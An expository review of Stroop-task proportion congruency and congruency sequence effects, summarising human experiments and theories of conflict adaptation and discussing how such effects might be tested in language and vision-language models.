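# Proportion congruency and conflict adaptation effects in language models

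## The Stroop task and how it is given to a language model

The Stroop task is a psychological test of attention. A person sees colour words in coloured ink and has to name the ink colour while ignoring the word. People answer more slowly and make more errors when the word names a different colour. This interference is smaller in lists where mismatches are common (the proportion congruency effect) and on trials right after a mismatch (the congruency sequence effect). One explanation for both effects is conflict adaptation, in which people pay closer attention to the ink colour after experiencing conflict between the word and the ink.

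Language models continue a text piece by piece, and vision-language models also take images. In 2025 and 2026, several groups gave such models the Stroop task, mostly to measure how much a mismatched word interferes with their answers. If proportion congruency and conflict adaptation effects also occur in models when many trials share one prompt, then how well a model follows a fixed instruction depends partly on earlier inputs, and testing it on isolated inputs can give misleading results.

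### What happens on a trial

The word RED in red ink makes a congruent trial, and RED in blue ink, where the right answer is "blue", makes an incongruent one. Neutral trials contain no colour name that could agree or compete with the ink. *Do Task Sets Compete in the Stroop Task and Other Selective Attention Paradigms?* (Parris, Hasshim and colleagues, 2023) gives the word *top* in blue as an example, and other experimenters use a row of Xs. Compared with neutral trials, incongruent words slow people down (interference, in the narrow sense) and congruent words speed them up (facilitation). The congruency effect combines the two, because it compares incongruent trials directly with congruent ones. Much of the literature calls that whole difference Stroop interference. Separating interference from facilitation requires a neutral baseline, and the choice of baseline matters. Parris and colleagues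 review experiments in which people named the ink of a congruent word more slowly than the ink of a row of Xs.

John Ridley Stroop's 1935 experiments had no congruent trials, as MacLeod (1991) points out in *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect*. Stroop timed people on whole cards of 100 items. Naming the inks of mismatched words took 110.3 seconds on average, 74 per cent longer than the 63.3 seconds for naming the colours of plain squares. The interference runs mostly from the word to the ink, since reading 100 words aloud took 43.3 seconds in mismatched ink and 41.0 in black, a difference far from significant.

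The oldest explanation of this asymmetry is practice. James McKeen Cattell argued in 1886 that people have connected written words with their names so often that reading is automatic, while naming a colour takes deliberate effort. Stroop found some support for this. After eight days of naming the ink colours of mismatched words, people took 34.8 seconds to read such words, up from 19.4 seconds before the practice, though most of the new interference had gone by a second test (22.0 seconds). MacLeod reviewed some 400 studies and concluded that automatic reading alone does not account for the full pattern of results, and that theories in which people process word and colour in parallel look more promising.

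The corresponding argument for models is that AI is "far more trained to read words than to name colors", as Suketu Patel puts it in PsyPost's *Advanced AI models suffer a near total collapse on classic psychology test*. This is an inference from what the models train on, but their behaviour fits it. Patel and two colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. According to heise's *Stroop effect*, the models were completely correct only when rows of Xs of the same length replaced the colour words. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. CLIP could detect the ink colour, but a legible colour word displaced it. When the word and ink did not match, CLIP's best-scoring caption named the right word 97.8 per cent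 of the time and the right ink about 20 per cent of the time. When scrambled letters replaced the colour word, about 78 per cent of its choices matched the ink.

### The effects as differences between differences

Write *I* for the average response time on incongruent trials and *C* for the average on congruent ones. The congruency effect is *I* − *C*. The list-wide proportion congruency effect compares that quantity across two lists:

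(*I* − *C* in a mostly congruent list) − (*I* − *C* in a mostly incongruent list)

*In Support of a Distinction between Voluntary and Stimulus-Driven Control* (Bugg and Crump, 2012) gives a typical comparison between a list with 75 per cent congruent trials and one with 25 per cent. In people, the word interferes more in the list where it usually matches the ink colour.

The item-specific version varies the proportion of congruent trials by word instead of by list. In the design that *Focusing on conflict in item-specific adaptive control* credits to Jacoby and colleagues, RED and BLUE appear mostly in their own colours, GREEN and YELLOW mostly in other colours, and the experimenter shuffles all four into one list that is half congruent overall. The congruency effect is still larger for RED and BLUE. Nobody can know which kind of word will appear next, so a single attention setting for the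 whole list cannot produce this difference.

The congruency sequence effect needs four averages, because it sorts trials by the one before. In the two-letter labels the first letter is the previous trial and the second the current one, so CI means an incongruent trial that follows a congruent one. The effect is

(CI − CC) − (II − IC)

or, in words, the congruency effect after a congruent trial minus the congruency effect after an incongruent trial. The first row below is an invented example. The other two rows come from a human Stroop experiment with predictable timing in *The role of temporal predictability for early attentional adjustments after conflict*.

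| | CC | CI | IC | II | CI − CC | II − IC | Sequence effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, ms | 600 | 720 | 620 | 700 | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| Human response times, ms | 516.1 | 621.7 | 532.7 | 622.2 | 105.7 | 89.5 | 16.2 |
| Human errors, % | 9 | 16 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The invented numbers show the textbook pattern, which Lee, Verhaeghen and colleagues (2025) describe as two-sided in *Meta-analytic evidence for the complex mechanisms underlying congruency sequence effect*. After an incongruent trial, people get faster on incongruent trials and slower on congruent ones. In the real data, people took 622 milliseconds on incongruent trials whatever came before, and the entire effect came from congruent trials, which slowed by about 17 milliseconds after an incongruent trial. *Distributional analyses reveal the individual differences in congruency sequence effect* also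 locates the effect in the congruent trials of its Stroop task. Comparing only CI with II therefore measures just half of the formula, and that half showed no effect in the experiment above.

The sequence effect can produce a list-wide effect on its own. In a randomly ordered list with 75 per cent congruent trials, three quarters of all trials follow a congruent one. With the invented figures of 120 milliseconds after a congruent trial and 80 after an incongruent one, the expected congruency effect is 0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 80 = 110 milliseconds. In a list with 25 per cent congruent trials, it is 90 milliseconds. This gives a list-wide effect of 20 milliseconds, even though only the immediately preceding trial has any influence.

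### Why "conflict adaptation" is not the name of the effect

Conflict adaptation is a proposed explanation for the patterns in data that both formulas describe. In the version set out in *Creatures of habit (and control)* (Egner, 2014), a person who sees RED in blue ink is drawn toward both "red" and "blue". A monitoring process detects this conflict, and attention to the ink increases for the next trial. After an easy congruent trial, it decreases again. *Strategic attention to memory* recounts how Botvinick and colleagues applied the same explanation to whole lists, deriving the proportion effect from the number of times a list raises or lowers control.

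The term "conflict adaptation" is used loosely. Lee and colleagues list "conflict adaptation effect" as a synonym for the congruency sequence effect, and many papers do the same. *Even with time, conflict adaptation is not made of expectancies* separates two senses of the term. As a label for the pattern, conflict adaptation is everywhere, but as a strategic reconfiguration of control after each conflict, it is "more an exception than the rule". Algom and Chajut (2019), in *Reclaiming the Stroop Effect Back From Control to Input-Driven Attention and Perception*, go further and see no compelling evidence for top-down control in the Stroop effect at all. Rival accounts explain the same patterns by repeated features or learned pairings of words with answers. Using the explanation's name for the observation therefore assumes the answer to that dispute. The mistake is more serious with a language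 model, because no one knows beforehand whether it has anything like monitoring. On its own, a positive value of (CI − CC) − (II − IC) in a model shows only a sequence effect.

### What an earlier trial leaves behind in a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses its entire input to compute a probability for each possible next token. Separate software picks one and appends it to the input, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A vision-language model converts an image into a series of numerical codes, then processes them along with the text.

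Response time has no good counterpart in this process. For a one-word answer, the model runs through much the same computation whether the trial is congruent or not, and the delay a user notices depends mainly on hardware and the length of input and output. Experimenters therefore record accuracy or the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Higher is better on both measures, so they reverse the subtraction inside each bracket of the formulas or use error rates, as in the table. The human experiment in the table showed a sequence effect in response times but not in errors, so a model experiment that counts only errors could miss a comparable effect. Probabilities are finer-grained, though the choice of scale can change the result. In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Hu (2025) scored 13 models by the logarithm of the probability of the correct colour. Two of them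 answered every trial correctly, so only their probabilities could still vary. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead compared accuracy across models of different sizes, treating the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, as the analogue of human processing time. This comparison shows how accuracy varies across models but does not measure how long one model works on one trial.

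In ordinary use a model's parameters, or weights, stay fixed. Its answers can nevertheless change with the material in the prompt, and the name for this is in-context learning. Show a model four English words each followed by its French translation, then a fifth English word, and it will usually supply the French, although no one told it to translate. A list of Stroop trials in a prompt is material of the same sort. Let *s* be the instruction, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on the trials, and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on the answers. On trial *n* the model computes

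P(*a*ₙ | *s*, *x*₁, *a*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁, *a*ₙ₋₁, *x*ₙ)

where the bar means "given". If the experimenter opens a fresh prompt for every trial, this reduces to P(*a*ₙ | *s*, *x*ₙ). The earlier trials have dropped out, and neither the proportion of congruent trials nor their order can make any difference. A person carries over memories, expectations, fatigue and a state of attention. With fixed weights, the model has only the text or image still in front of it.

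Any text kept in the prompt remains available to the model in full. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, contrast this with human memory tasks, where each item disappears immediately and decays quickly, while a model can reliably reproduce long earlier sequences. The prompt can also include the model's own past answers, which can affect how it does the task. Hu and Lewis showed this in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024), using the *n*-back task, which asks whether the current letter matches the one *n* steps earlier. They told the model Gemma 2 27B to look two or three letters back, gave it demonstrations, and then filled the history with answers that were right only for looking one letter back. The longer that run of wrong answers, the more the model favoured the one-back rule over its instructions.

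In ordinary conversations, a model's earlier replies influence its later ones less consistently. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed 2,973 conversations with every earlier model reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". Final scores rose by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7 per cent of these, replacing at least one of the replies helped, though most single replacements changed nothing.

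### Presentation formats

The simplest format is one coloured word in one image. Wang and colleagues tested 47 models on a benchmark with 488 Stroop items of this kind, which varied in font, size, position and background. Teker and colleagues crossed ten words with ten ink colours to make 100 images, 90 of them incongruent. They gave each image to the model separately, so the images did not form a mostly incongruent list. Such experiments can measure a congruency effect but not proportion or sequence effects.

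A model without image input needs a written substitute for ink, such as a line that gives the word as RED and its colour as blue. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 54 models this way in *CogBattery*, scoring accuracy and setting no time limits. The format is easy to use and ensures that the model receives the colour. But both features are now words, so the advantage of reading over colour naming no longer explains why one would dominate the other, and the model has to select the right field of a short text. The trial orders came from three human participants, but the published description marks earlier items as visible only for the *n*-back and go/no-go tasks. It doesn't specify whether the models could also see earlier Stroop trials, which a sequence effect would require.

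Several trials can be presented at once by putting several words in one image. PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* summarises a study in which Patel and colleagues used lists of up to 40 words and had the models name the ink colours in order, much as Stroop did with cards. Hu used only two words, which share no colour, and treated the first as the previous trial and the second as the current one. In both designs the model receives the whole image before it gives its first answer, so the later trials are already in the input while it answers the earlier ones. One trial counts as previous to another only because the model answers it first.

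Giving one trial per turn of a conversation comes closest to the usual laboratory procedure. de Langis and colleagues did this with a card-sorting test rather than Stroop, presenting 102 cards with feedback on each choice. Later trials are absent from the prompt until their turn comes, and each answer is added to the prompt for the next trial. If the model writes the answers, its errors accumulate in the history. An experimenter can instead insert the correct answers, which keeps the errors out but gives the model a history it did not produce.

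## Human experiments on list proportion and the previous trial

People show both effects reliably, but psychologists still dispute the cause. Most of the proposed explanations require only that a person remembers something about earlier trials. A language model can use information about earlier trials when they are in its prompt, so the controls that psychologists devised for people matter for experiments on models too.

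### Expectation as the first explanation

Papers on the proportion effect usually trace it to Logan and Zbrodoff (1979) and to Lowe and Mitterer (1982). Lowe and Mitterer wrote that "attentional strategies may be actively chosen to suit prevailing conditions" (quoted in Bugg and Diede, 2017). Reading the word usually helps when most words match their ink colour, so a person divides attention between word and colour. If most words mismatch, the person does better to attend only to the colour.

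Data from a 2010 paper by Blais and colleagues show how large the effect can be. Fifteen people each named ink colours on 19,000 trials over eight to ten hours. The trials came in blocks of 100, and the share of congruent trials in a block ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The table gives the congruency effect in milliseconds for four of these proportions, split by whether the previous trial was congruent.

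| Congruent trials in the block | Congruency effect after a congruent trial | Congruency effect after an incongruent trial | Sequence effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82 | 56 | 26 |
| 25% | 87 | 53 | 34 |
| 50% | 116 | 72 | 44 |
| 75% | 146 | 105 | 41 |

The sequence effect can't explain these figures, although it can produce a list-wide effect on its own. The values in both middle columns rise with the proportion, so the list made a difference even among trials that followed the same kind of trial. The sequence effect did not change reliably with the proportion.

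The previous-trial finding comes from the flanker task, in which a person identifies the letter in the middle of a row while ignoring the letters around it, which may call for the same answer or a different one. In *Optimizing the Use of Information*, Gratton, Coles and Donchin (1992) ran four experiments that manipulated what people expected the surrounding letters to be, and the interference changed accordingly. They proposed that each trial has a parallel phase, in which people process the whole row, and a focused phase, in which they isolate the target. On this account, people answer from whichever phase they expect to be more useful. After a congruent trial, they expect another congruent one and let the surrounding letters influence their answer.

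Both original explanations therefore attribute the effects to expectation and strategy. The idea that conflict itself triggers the adjustment became dominant only after Botvinick and colleagues published their conflict-monitoring model in 2001.

### The word as a clue to the answer

Changing the proportion of congruent trials also changes how well the word predicts the ink colour. The table shows what a person could learn about the word RED in a list with four colours.

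| List | RED in red ink | RED in other inks | Best guess from the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% congruent | 75% | 8.3% in each of three | "red", right 75% of the time |
| 50% congruent | 50% | 16.7% in each of three | "red", right 50% of the time |
| 25% congruent, mismatches evenly spread | 25% | 25% in each of three | nothing better than chance |
| 25% congruent, one fixed mismatch | 25% | 75% in one | the mismatching colour, right 75% of the time |

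If a person learns which ink colour usually goes with each word and prepares that answer on seeing the word, congruent trials get faster in the 75 per cent congruent list and the congruency effect grows. When each word's mismatches always use the same colour, this preparation speeds up incongruent trials instead and the effect shrinks. When the mismatches are spread evenly across colours, preparation does neither, but the effect is still smaller than in the 75 per cent list, where learning has inflated it. These differences can all arise without any change in attention to the ink.

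Such learning happens quickly even without conflict. Schmidt, Crump and colleagues (2007) used words unrelated to colour and printed each one mostly in one colour. MOVE, for instance, usually appeared in orange. People answered faster when a word appeared in its usual colour.

Contingency learning also explains the item-specific effect, which conflict adaptation handles awkwardly. To relax attention for RED and tighten it for GREEN, a person must already have read the word. Schmidt (2013), in *Questioning conflict adaptation*, describes an experiment that separates the two explanations with three kinds of incongruent trial, all in red ink:

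- GREEN, a word that appeared mostly in red
- YELLOW, a word that appeared mostly in green
- BLUE, a word that appeared mostly in blue

GREEN and YELLOW were both mostly incongruent, but only GREEN predicted the correct response, and people responded to it faster. YELLOW and BLUE were equally poor predictors of red but differed in how often they conflicted with their ink color. Conflict adaptation should make YELLOW easier than BLUE, but the experiment found no sign of this. Hazeltine and Mordkoff (2014) reached the same conclusion by varying how often particular word-color pairs appeared, partly independently of the proportion of congruent trials.

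Bugg and Hutchison (2013) disagreed. They presented mostly incongruent words in many different colours, so that no single answer became likely, and people still named the ink colour on incongruent trials faster for these words than for mostly congruent ones. Schmidt (2018), in *Evidence against conflict monitoring and adaptation*, replies that the pairs still differed in frequency. An incongruent pairing appeared about 12 times for a mostly incongruent word and about 4 times for a mostly congruent one, and people are sensitive to such differences even when neither pairing is common. The reply is reasonable and makes the item-specific effect poor evidence for conflict adaptation, but it does not rule out adaptation to particular items.

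### Separating the list from its items

The list-wide effect is easier to isolate. An experimenter can fill one list with mostly congruent inducer items and another with mostly incongruent ones, then measure the effect on diagnostic items, which are congruent on half of their trials in both lists. Contingency learning about the diagnostic words cannot produce a difference between the lists, because those words predict their ink colors equally well in both.

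Early results went against conflict adaptation. Bugg and colleagues (2008) and Blais and Bunge (2010) found a proportion effect on inducer items but not on diagnostic items. Hutchison (2011), Bugg and Chanani (2011) and others then found one on diagnostic items. Bugg (2014) proposed that people adjust attention only as a last resort, when the words in a mostly incongruent list give no usable clue to the answer.

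Spinelli and Lupker tested that proposal in *Robust evidence for proactive conflict adaptation in the proportion-congruent paradigm*. They suspected that the earlier failures had more ordinary causes. In several of those experiments, the diagnostic items were two to four times rarer than the inducers, so they may have drawn attention because they were unusual. Blais and Bunge also had people press arbitrary keys for many colours, which burdens memory. Spinelli and Lupker therefore showed every word equally often and had 48 students say the colours aloud.

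The experiment used eight colours, four for inducers and four for diagnostic items. In the mostly congruent list, each inducer word appeared 21 times in its own colour and once in each of three others. In the mostly incongruent list, it appeared 21 times in one wrong colour and once each in its own colour and the two remaining ones. Each diagnostic word appeared 12 times in its own colour and 4 times in each of three others in both lists. Overall, the mostly congruent list was 68.75 per cent congruent and the mostly incongruent list was 27.08 per cent congruent.

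| Items | Congruency effect, mostly congruent list | Congruency effect, mostly incongruent list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducer | 171 ms | 58 ms | 113 ms |
| Diagnostic | 131 ms | 84 ms | 47 ms |

The diagnostic items showed a clear proportion effect, though a smaller one than the inducers. People had also learned some of the word-colour pairings. Among incongruent inducers in the mostly incongruent list, they answered 15 milliseconds faster when a word appeared in its usual wrong colour than in a rare one. Finding both effects together is a problem for the last-resort account, under which learning the pairings should have made attentional adjustment unnecessary.

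A defender of that account could answer that the pairings helped on only 84 of the 140 incongruent trials in that list, so there was still reason to adjust attention. Spinelli and Lupker anticipated this objection, and their next experiment allowed each inducer word only two colours, as in the studies that had found no evidence of adaptation. They report evidence for adaptation in all three of their experiments.

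### Learning the pace

Even when the diagnostic items are matched, the lists differ in overall speed. Weighting Spinelli and Lupker's averages by the number of trials gives about 739 milliseconds per answer in the mostly congruent list and 787 in the mostly incongruent one. On the temporal-learning account, people learn when to answer as well as what to answer. In a fast list they get ready to respond early, which helps on easy trials but leaves them badly timed for hard ones. In a slow list they get ready later, so congruent trials lose some of their advantage and the congruency effect shrinks, even though attention to the word is the same.

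If this is right, lists that differ in difficulty for any other reason should show the same pattern. Schmidt tested this by having people identify targets that were easy or hard to see, with no distracting word. The difference between easy and hard targets was larger when most of the list was easy. A version with inducer and diagnostic items also produced the pattern on the diagnostic items, as did another in which difficulty depended on how predictable the answers were. Kinoshita and Lupker had similarly found in 2003 that people read common words faster than rare ones, and that this advantage grew when the preceding items were quick to identify.

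Temporal learning can also explain an apparent case of conflict adaptation. Spinelli and Lupker describe a 2017 experiment by Schmidt in which people responded to a direction word such as "left" after seeing another direction word that they had to ignore. Diagnostic items showed a proportion effect in the control condition but not in a condition designed to stop people from using the timing of earlier responses.

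It is less clear how much of the list-wide effect in the ordinary Stroop task comes from timing. When Kinoshita and colleagues (2011) controlled for the previous response time in a related task, some of the proportion effect remained. Schmidt points out that one previous response is a weak measure of what a person has learned about the pace of a whole list, but acknowledges that conflict adaptation might explain the remainder. A model giving one-word answers has no comparable pace to learn, so the timing explanation does not directly apply to it.

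### Location and typeface

The size of people's congruency effect can also depend on where a stimulus appears on the screen. Crump, Gong and Milliken (2006) showed participants a colour word, then a block of colour above or below the centre. The colour usually matched the word in one location and usually differed from it in the other. The congruency effect was larger in the mostly congruent location, even though the word did not predict the colour over the whole experiment. Bugg, Jacoby and Toth (2008) found a similar result using two typefaces instead of two locations.

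Contingency learning can still explain this if people learn about combinations of word and location. For example, the word BLUE may predict the colour blue above the centre and red below it. But Crump and Milliken (2009) added words that appeared equally often in matching and mismatching colours at both locations, and these words still showed a larger congruency effect in the mostly congruent location. Schmidt's remaining explanation is that people keep a quick rhythm for one location and a slow rhythm for the other, and switch between them from trial to trial. He calls this speculative and says that nobody had shown people could do it. The context-specific results were therefore among the harder ones for him to explain.

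### Telling people the proportion

If people choose a strategy, as Lowe and Mitterer thought, telling them what to expect might be enough to produce a proportion congruency effect. *Proportion congruency effects* (Entel, Tzelgov and Bereby-Meyer, 2014) tested this with 28 Hebrew-speaking students and four colours. Half of the students were told that most stimuli would be congruent, and the other half that most would be incongruent. In the first 120 trials, both groups actually saw equal numbers of congruent and incongruent stimuli. In the next 120, 80 per cent of the stimuli were of the kind each group had been told to expect. There was no practice and no break between the two parts.

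| Part | Told "mostly congruent" | Told "mostly incongruent" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 trials, 50% congruent for both groups | 142 ms | 84 ms | 58 ms |
| Next 120 trials, 80% or 20% congruent | 178 ms | 26 ms | 152 ms |

In the first part, both groups saw the same mix of trials, but their congruency effects still differed by 58 milliseconds. The word-colour pairings were equally informative for both groups and the amount of conflict was the same, so the difference must come from the instruction about the proportion. In the second part, the trials matched the announced proportion, and the difference grew by another 94 milliseconds. Entel and colleagues attribute this increase to learning, but they note that the amount of conflict also changed, so conflict adaptation could explain it as well.

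Entel and colleagues also found no difference in the instruction effect between the first and second halves of the first part, although by then people had seen dozens of trials that contradicted what they had been told. If people continually adjusted to the conflict they experienced, the two groups should have become more alike. With 14 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a gradual change.

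Entel and colleagues did the same with particular words in a second experiment, with 34 students. They told one group that RED and BLUE would appear mostly as congruent stimuli and YELLOW and GREEN mostly as incongruent ones, and told the other group the reverse. The first 120 trials were again evenly balanced, this time for every word, and the announced proportions held only in the next 120. The list as a whole was half congruent throughout.

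This time the instruction alone had no measurable effect. In the first part, the congruency effect was about the same for both sets of words, and a Bayesian analysis put the probability of no instruction effect at 0.85. Once the words actually appeared in the stated proportions, an item-specific effect of about 100 milliseconds emerged. People responded 41 milliseconds faster on congruent trials when the word was mostly congruent, and 59 milliseconds faster on incongruent trials when it was mostly incongruent.

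Entel and colleagues conclude that an instruction can be enough to set control for a whole list, while the item-specific effect depends on learning. The second conclusion fits an earlier experiment by Schmidt and De Houwer (2012), who told people that certain neutral words would usually appear in certain colours and found no effect when the pairings did not actually occur. But four word-specific rules are harder to keep in mind than one statement about the list, as Entel and colleagues acknowledge, and a simpler item-specific instruction might have worked.

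The list-wide result shows that people can set their attention in advance. It does not show conflict adaptation in the sense used here, because the two groups differed before they had experienced any conflict. Someone who rejects conflict monitoring can still accept this result. Schmidt separates the uncontroversial claim that people control their attention from the disputed claim that each conflict triggers an adjustment.

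### Repeated features and the previous trial

Repetition is the main complication in the congruency sequence effect. If the word BLUE appears in blue ink twice in a row, a person can just repeat the answer. In a four-colour experiment, thirty people naming ink colours aloud took 644 milliseconds on such exact repetitions and 773 milliseconds when a congruent stimulus followed a different congruent one. For incongruent stimuli, they took 698 milliseconds on exact repetitions and 878 milliseconds when consecutive stimuli had no colour in common.

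An exact repetition is possible only when both trials are congruent or both are incongruent. It therefore lowers CC and II but not CI or IC, and both reductions enlarge (CI − CC) − (II − IC). Partial repetitions, such as when the word on one trial names the ink of the next, further complicate the comparison. Feature binding is the general name for these influences. To avoid them, Mayr, Awh and Laurey (2003) analysed only pairs of trials in which both the target and the distractors changed, and the sequence effect in their flanker data disappeared. Other experimenters who removed repetitions still found an effect, but it was smaller.

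Removing every kind of repetition requires at least four colours. If RED in blue ink is followed by another incongruent trial, and neither red nor blue may appear again as word or ink, the next stimulus has to combine two other colours. With four colours spread evenly, removing repetitions leaves 3/4 of CC trial pairs, 1/2 each of CI and IC pairs, and 1/6 of II pairs.

The extra colours reintroduce contingency learning. Experimenters tend to use equal numbers of congruent and incongruent trials, and with four colours this makes the word RED three times as likely to appear in red as in any other single colour. Congruent trials are then also more predictable. Schmidt and colleagues had already found in 2007, using words unrelated to colour, that predictability helped more after a predictable trial than after an unpredictable one. This is the same pattern as a congruency sequence effect, although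 the task had no congruent or incongruent trials.

Schmidt and De Houwer (2011) therefore paired every distractor equally often with every target and also removed the repetitions. The sequence effect in response times disappeared in both a Stroop and a flanker task. Their Stroop task used key presses. The four-colour experiment with 30 people repeated the test with spoken answers, using 800 trials of which 25 per cent were congruent, so the word gave no clue to the ink. After the removal of repetitions, the averages were:

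| CC | CI | IC | II | CI − CC | II − IC | Sequence effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 773 ms | 863 ms | 817 ms | 878 ms | 90 ms | 61 ms | 29 ms |

A sequence effect remained, but it was smaller than the 37 milliseconds found with the repetitions included. The experimenters argued that the key-press task had probably produced too little conflict to reveal adaptation. Their result is good evidence that binding and contingency learning do not explain everything. It is weaker evidence that people concentrated harder on the ink after a conflict, because incongruent trials were 15 milliseconds slower after an incongruent trial rather than faster, and congruent trials were 44 milliseconds slower.

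One alternative explanation is that people slow down when the kind of trial changes. An incongruent stimulus suggests two answers and a congruent one suggests only one, so people may need a moment to adjust. If each change adds *k* milliseconds, CI and IC both rise by *k* and the sequence effect is 2*k*, even with no change in attention to the word.

The experimenters rejected this explanation because the congruency effect was 105 milliseconds when the kind of trial repeated and only 46 when it changed, whereas a fixed cost should leave the two equal. But the difference between those figures is

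(II − CC) − (CI − IC) = (IC + II) − (CC + CI)

which is just the overall slowing after incongruent trials, counted twice. A fixed switching cost combined with such a slowing reproduces all four averages, so the averages cannot exclude it. Errors may be more informative. In one experiment, Schmidt and De Houwer separated mistakes in which people gave the word from other wrong key presses. The other mistakes became more common after a change in the kind of trial, while word-reading mistakes did not become rarer after a conflict. The evidence for a switching cost comes from the errors of that one experiment.

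### How far the case against conflict adaptation goes

In a 2013 review, Schmidt called the evidence ambiguous and said it was too early to abandon conflict adaptation. By 2018, Schmidt considered it most likely an illusion. The alternative is appealing because it needs only one kind of process. In this account, people store each trial in memory, and a similar stimulus brings back the earlier response. Contingency learning comes from many stored trials, feature binding from the most recent one, and temporal learning from the response times stored with each trial. A computer simulation based on this account reproduces a range of the disputed effects without measuring conflict or adjusting attention.

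Supporters of conflict monitoring also cite evidence from the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that is more active after conflict. Sheth and colleagues (2012) found single neurons there whose activity followed the conflict on both the current and the previous trial, and the sequence effect disappeared after surgical lesions in the area. Schmidt replies that conflict and response time are correlated, since people take longer on incongruent trials. Grinband and colleagues (2011) found that activity in this region kept rising until a person responded, even when people did not have to identify a stimulus and only pressed a key when it vanished. The lesion result is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it does not show whether the damage affected conflict monitoring or learning about time.

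Contingency learning and binding cannot fully explain the behavioural results. Spinelli and Lupker's diagnostic items and the spoken four-colour task both showed an effect after controlling for them. Conflict adaptation remains a plausible explanation of these remaining effects. A sceptic would have to attribute them to timing or switching costs, which are harder to remove from an experiment. The remaining list-wide effect is less than half the difference on the inducer items, while the sequence effect in the spoken task shrank only from 37 to 29 milliseconds.

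### Transfer from one task to another

Repeated features or learned answers would not easily explain a sequence effect between two tasks with nothing in common. Kan and colleagues reported such effects in 2013. In their first experiment, people alternated between reading sentences and doing Stroop trials. Some sentences were misleading at first, such as "The basketball player accepted the contract would have to be negotiated", where "the contract" looks like the object of "accepted" until the reader reaches "would". Adding "that" after "accepted" removes the difficulty. After a misleading sentence, people handled conflict better on the next Stroop trial.

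Two more experiments replaced the sentences with a Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. Kan and colleagues found better Stroop accuracy after the ambiguous cube than after an unambiguous one. For comparison, they also showed unambiguous cubes that the computer switched between orientations, which should cause no inner conflict and therefore no sequence effect.

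In *Is there evidence for cross-domain congruency sequence effect?*, Aczel, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) repeated all three experiments with much larger samples. The sentence experiment included 153 English speakers from Australia, Singapore and Britain, and the two cube experiments included 178 and 94 Hungarian speakers. The ordinary Stroop effect appeared in all three experiments, at 39 to 45 milliseconds, so the tasks worked.

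The sentence experiment had mixed results. The sequence effect in response times was 3.9 milliseconds, too small and uncertain to count for or against transfer. In accuracy it was about 5 percentage points, and the data were roughly ten times as likely under a transfer effect as under none. The accuracy effect came from incongruent Stroop trials, which people answered more accurately after a misleading sentence, as conflict adaptation predicts. But sentences and colour words are both verbal, so this is not transfer between wholly unrelated tasks.

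With the ambiguous cube, neither response times nor accuracy gave a clear result. Kan and colleagues had expected people who saw more flips to show a larger effect, but Aczel and colleagues found moderate evidence against this in response times. Results with the computer-switched cube were also inconclusive. Aczel and colleagues suggest that watching a cube flip may not create the relevant kind of conflict, or may not be unpleasant enough. On one theory, people increase control because conflict feels bad.

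Other findings on transfer are just as divided. Hsu and Novick reported transfer in the opposite direction, with people recovering better from misleading spoken instructions after an incongruent Stroop trial. Feldman and colleagues had people respond to some stimuli and hold back on others, and found a sequence effect only when the rule for holding back stayed the same from one trial to the next. Egner had proposed that control increases only for the kind of conflict a person has just met. If so, transfer would be uncommon even if conflict adaptation is real.

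## Mechanisms that could produce the effects

Human experiments have not settled whether the effects occur because attention becomes more selective after conflict or because people remember particular earlier trials. Psychologists have specified both explanations as computations, so we can ask what each would do in a language model. Research on in-context learning suggests a third explanation, that the language model uses earlier trials as evidence about what the task is.

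### Conflict monitoring

Older theories described what attentional control does but not what triggers it, so they implied an unexplained agent in the head that decides when control is needed. *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) proposed that the trigger is conflict, defined as the simultaneous activation of incompatible representations, such as the answers "red" and "blue". The paper extended existing neural-network simulations with a unit that measures this conflict.

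The Stroop network has units for the word, the ink colour and the possible responses. It also has a unit for each task, colour naming and word reading, and the colour-naming unit strengthens the path from ink to response. The response units inhibit one another, and the conflict among them is

*E* = −Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ *a*ⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ

where *a*ᵢ is the activity of response unit *i* and *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between two units, negative when they inhibit each other. With two responses, *E* is proportional to the product of their activities. Activities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a product of 0.09, and activities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. If only one response is active, there is no conflict. In the simulation, conflict was highest on incongruent trials, and it rose further when the colour-naming unit was weak.

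The conflict on trial *t* then sets the level of control, *C*, for the next trial:

*C*(*t* + 1) = λ*C*(*t*) + (1 − λ)(α*E*(*t*) + β)

Here α and β are scaling constants, and λ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly control changes. After a trial with high *E*, the colour-naming unit gets more input, so the word interferes less and helps less. A run of easy trials lowers *C* again.

The most recent trial has a weight of 1 − λ in this average, and each step further back multiplies the weight by λ. Botvinick and colleagues set λ to 0.5 to reproduce the previous-trial effect in the flanker task, which gives the last trial half the weight. For the list effect in the Stroop task they used 0.95, so the last trial has only 5 per cent of the weight and a trial's influence halves after about 14 more trials. They showed that the same rule can produce either effect, but not that a single value of λ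 produces both in the same task.

The Stroop simulation matched data from Tzelgov and colleagues (1992), who varied the share of incongruent trials by adding neutral ones. Incongruent trials made up 12.5, 25 or 37.5 per cent of a list, always with an equal number of congruent trials. Interference, measured against neutral trials, shrank as incongruent trials became more common, while facilitation did not change reliably. The design favours conflict monitoring because a colour word matched its ink half the time in every list, so differences in how well words predicted matching inks cannot explain the result.

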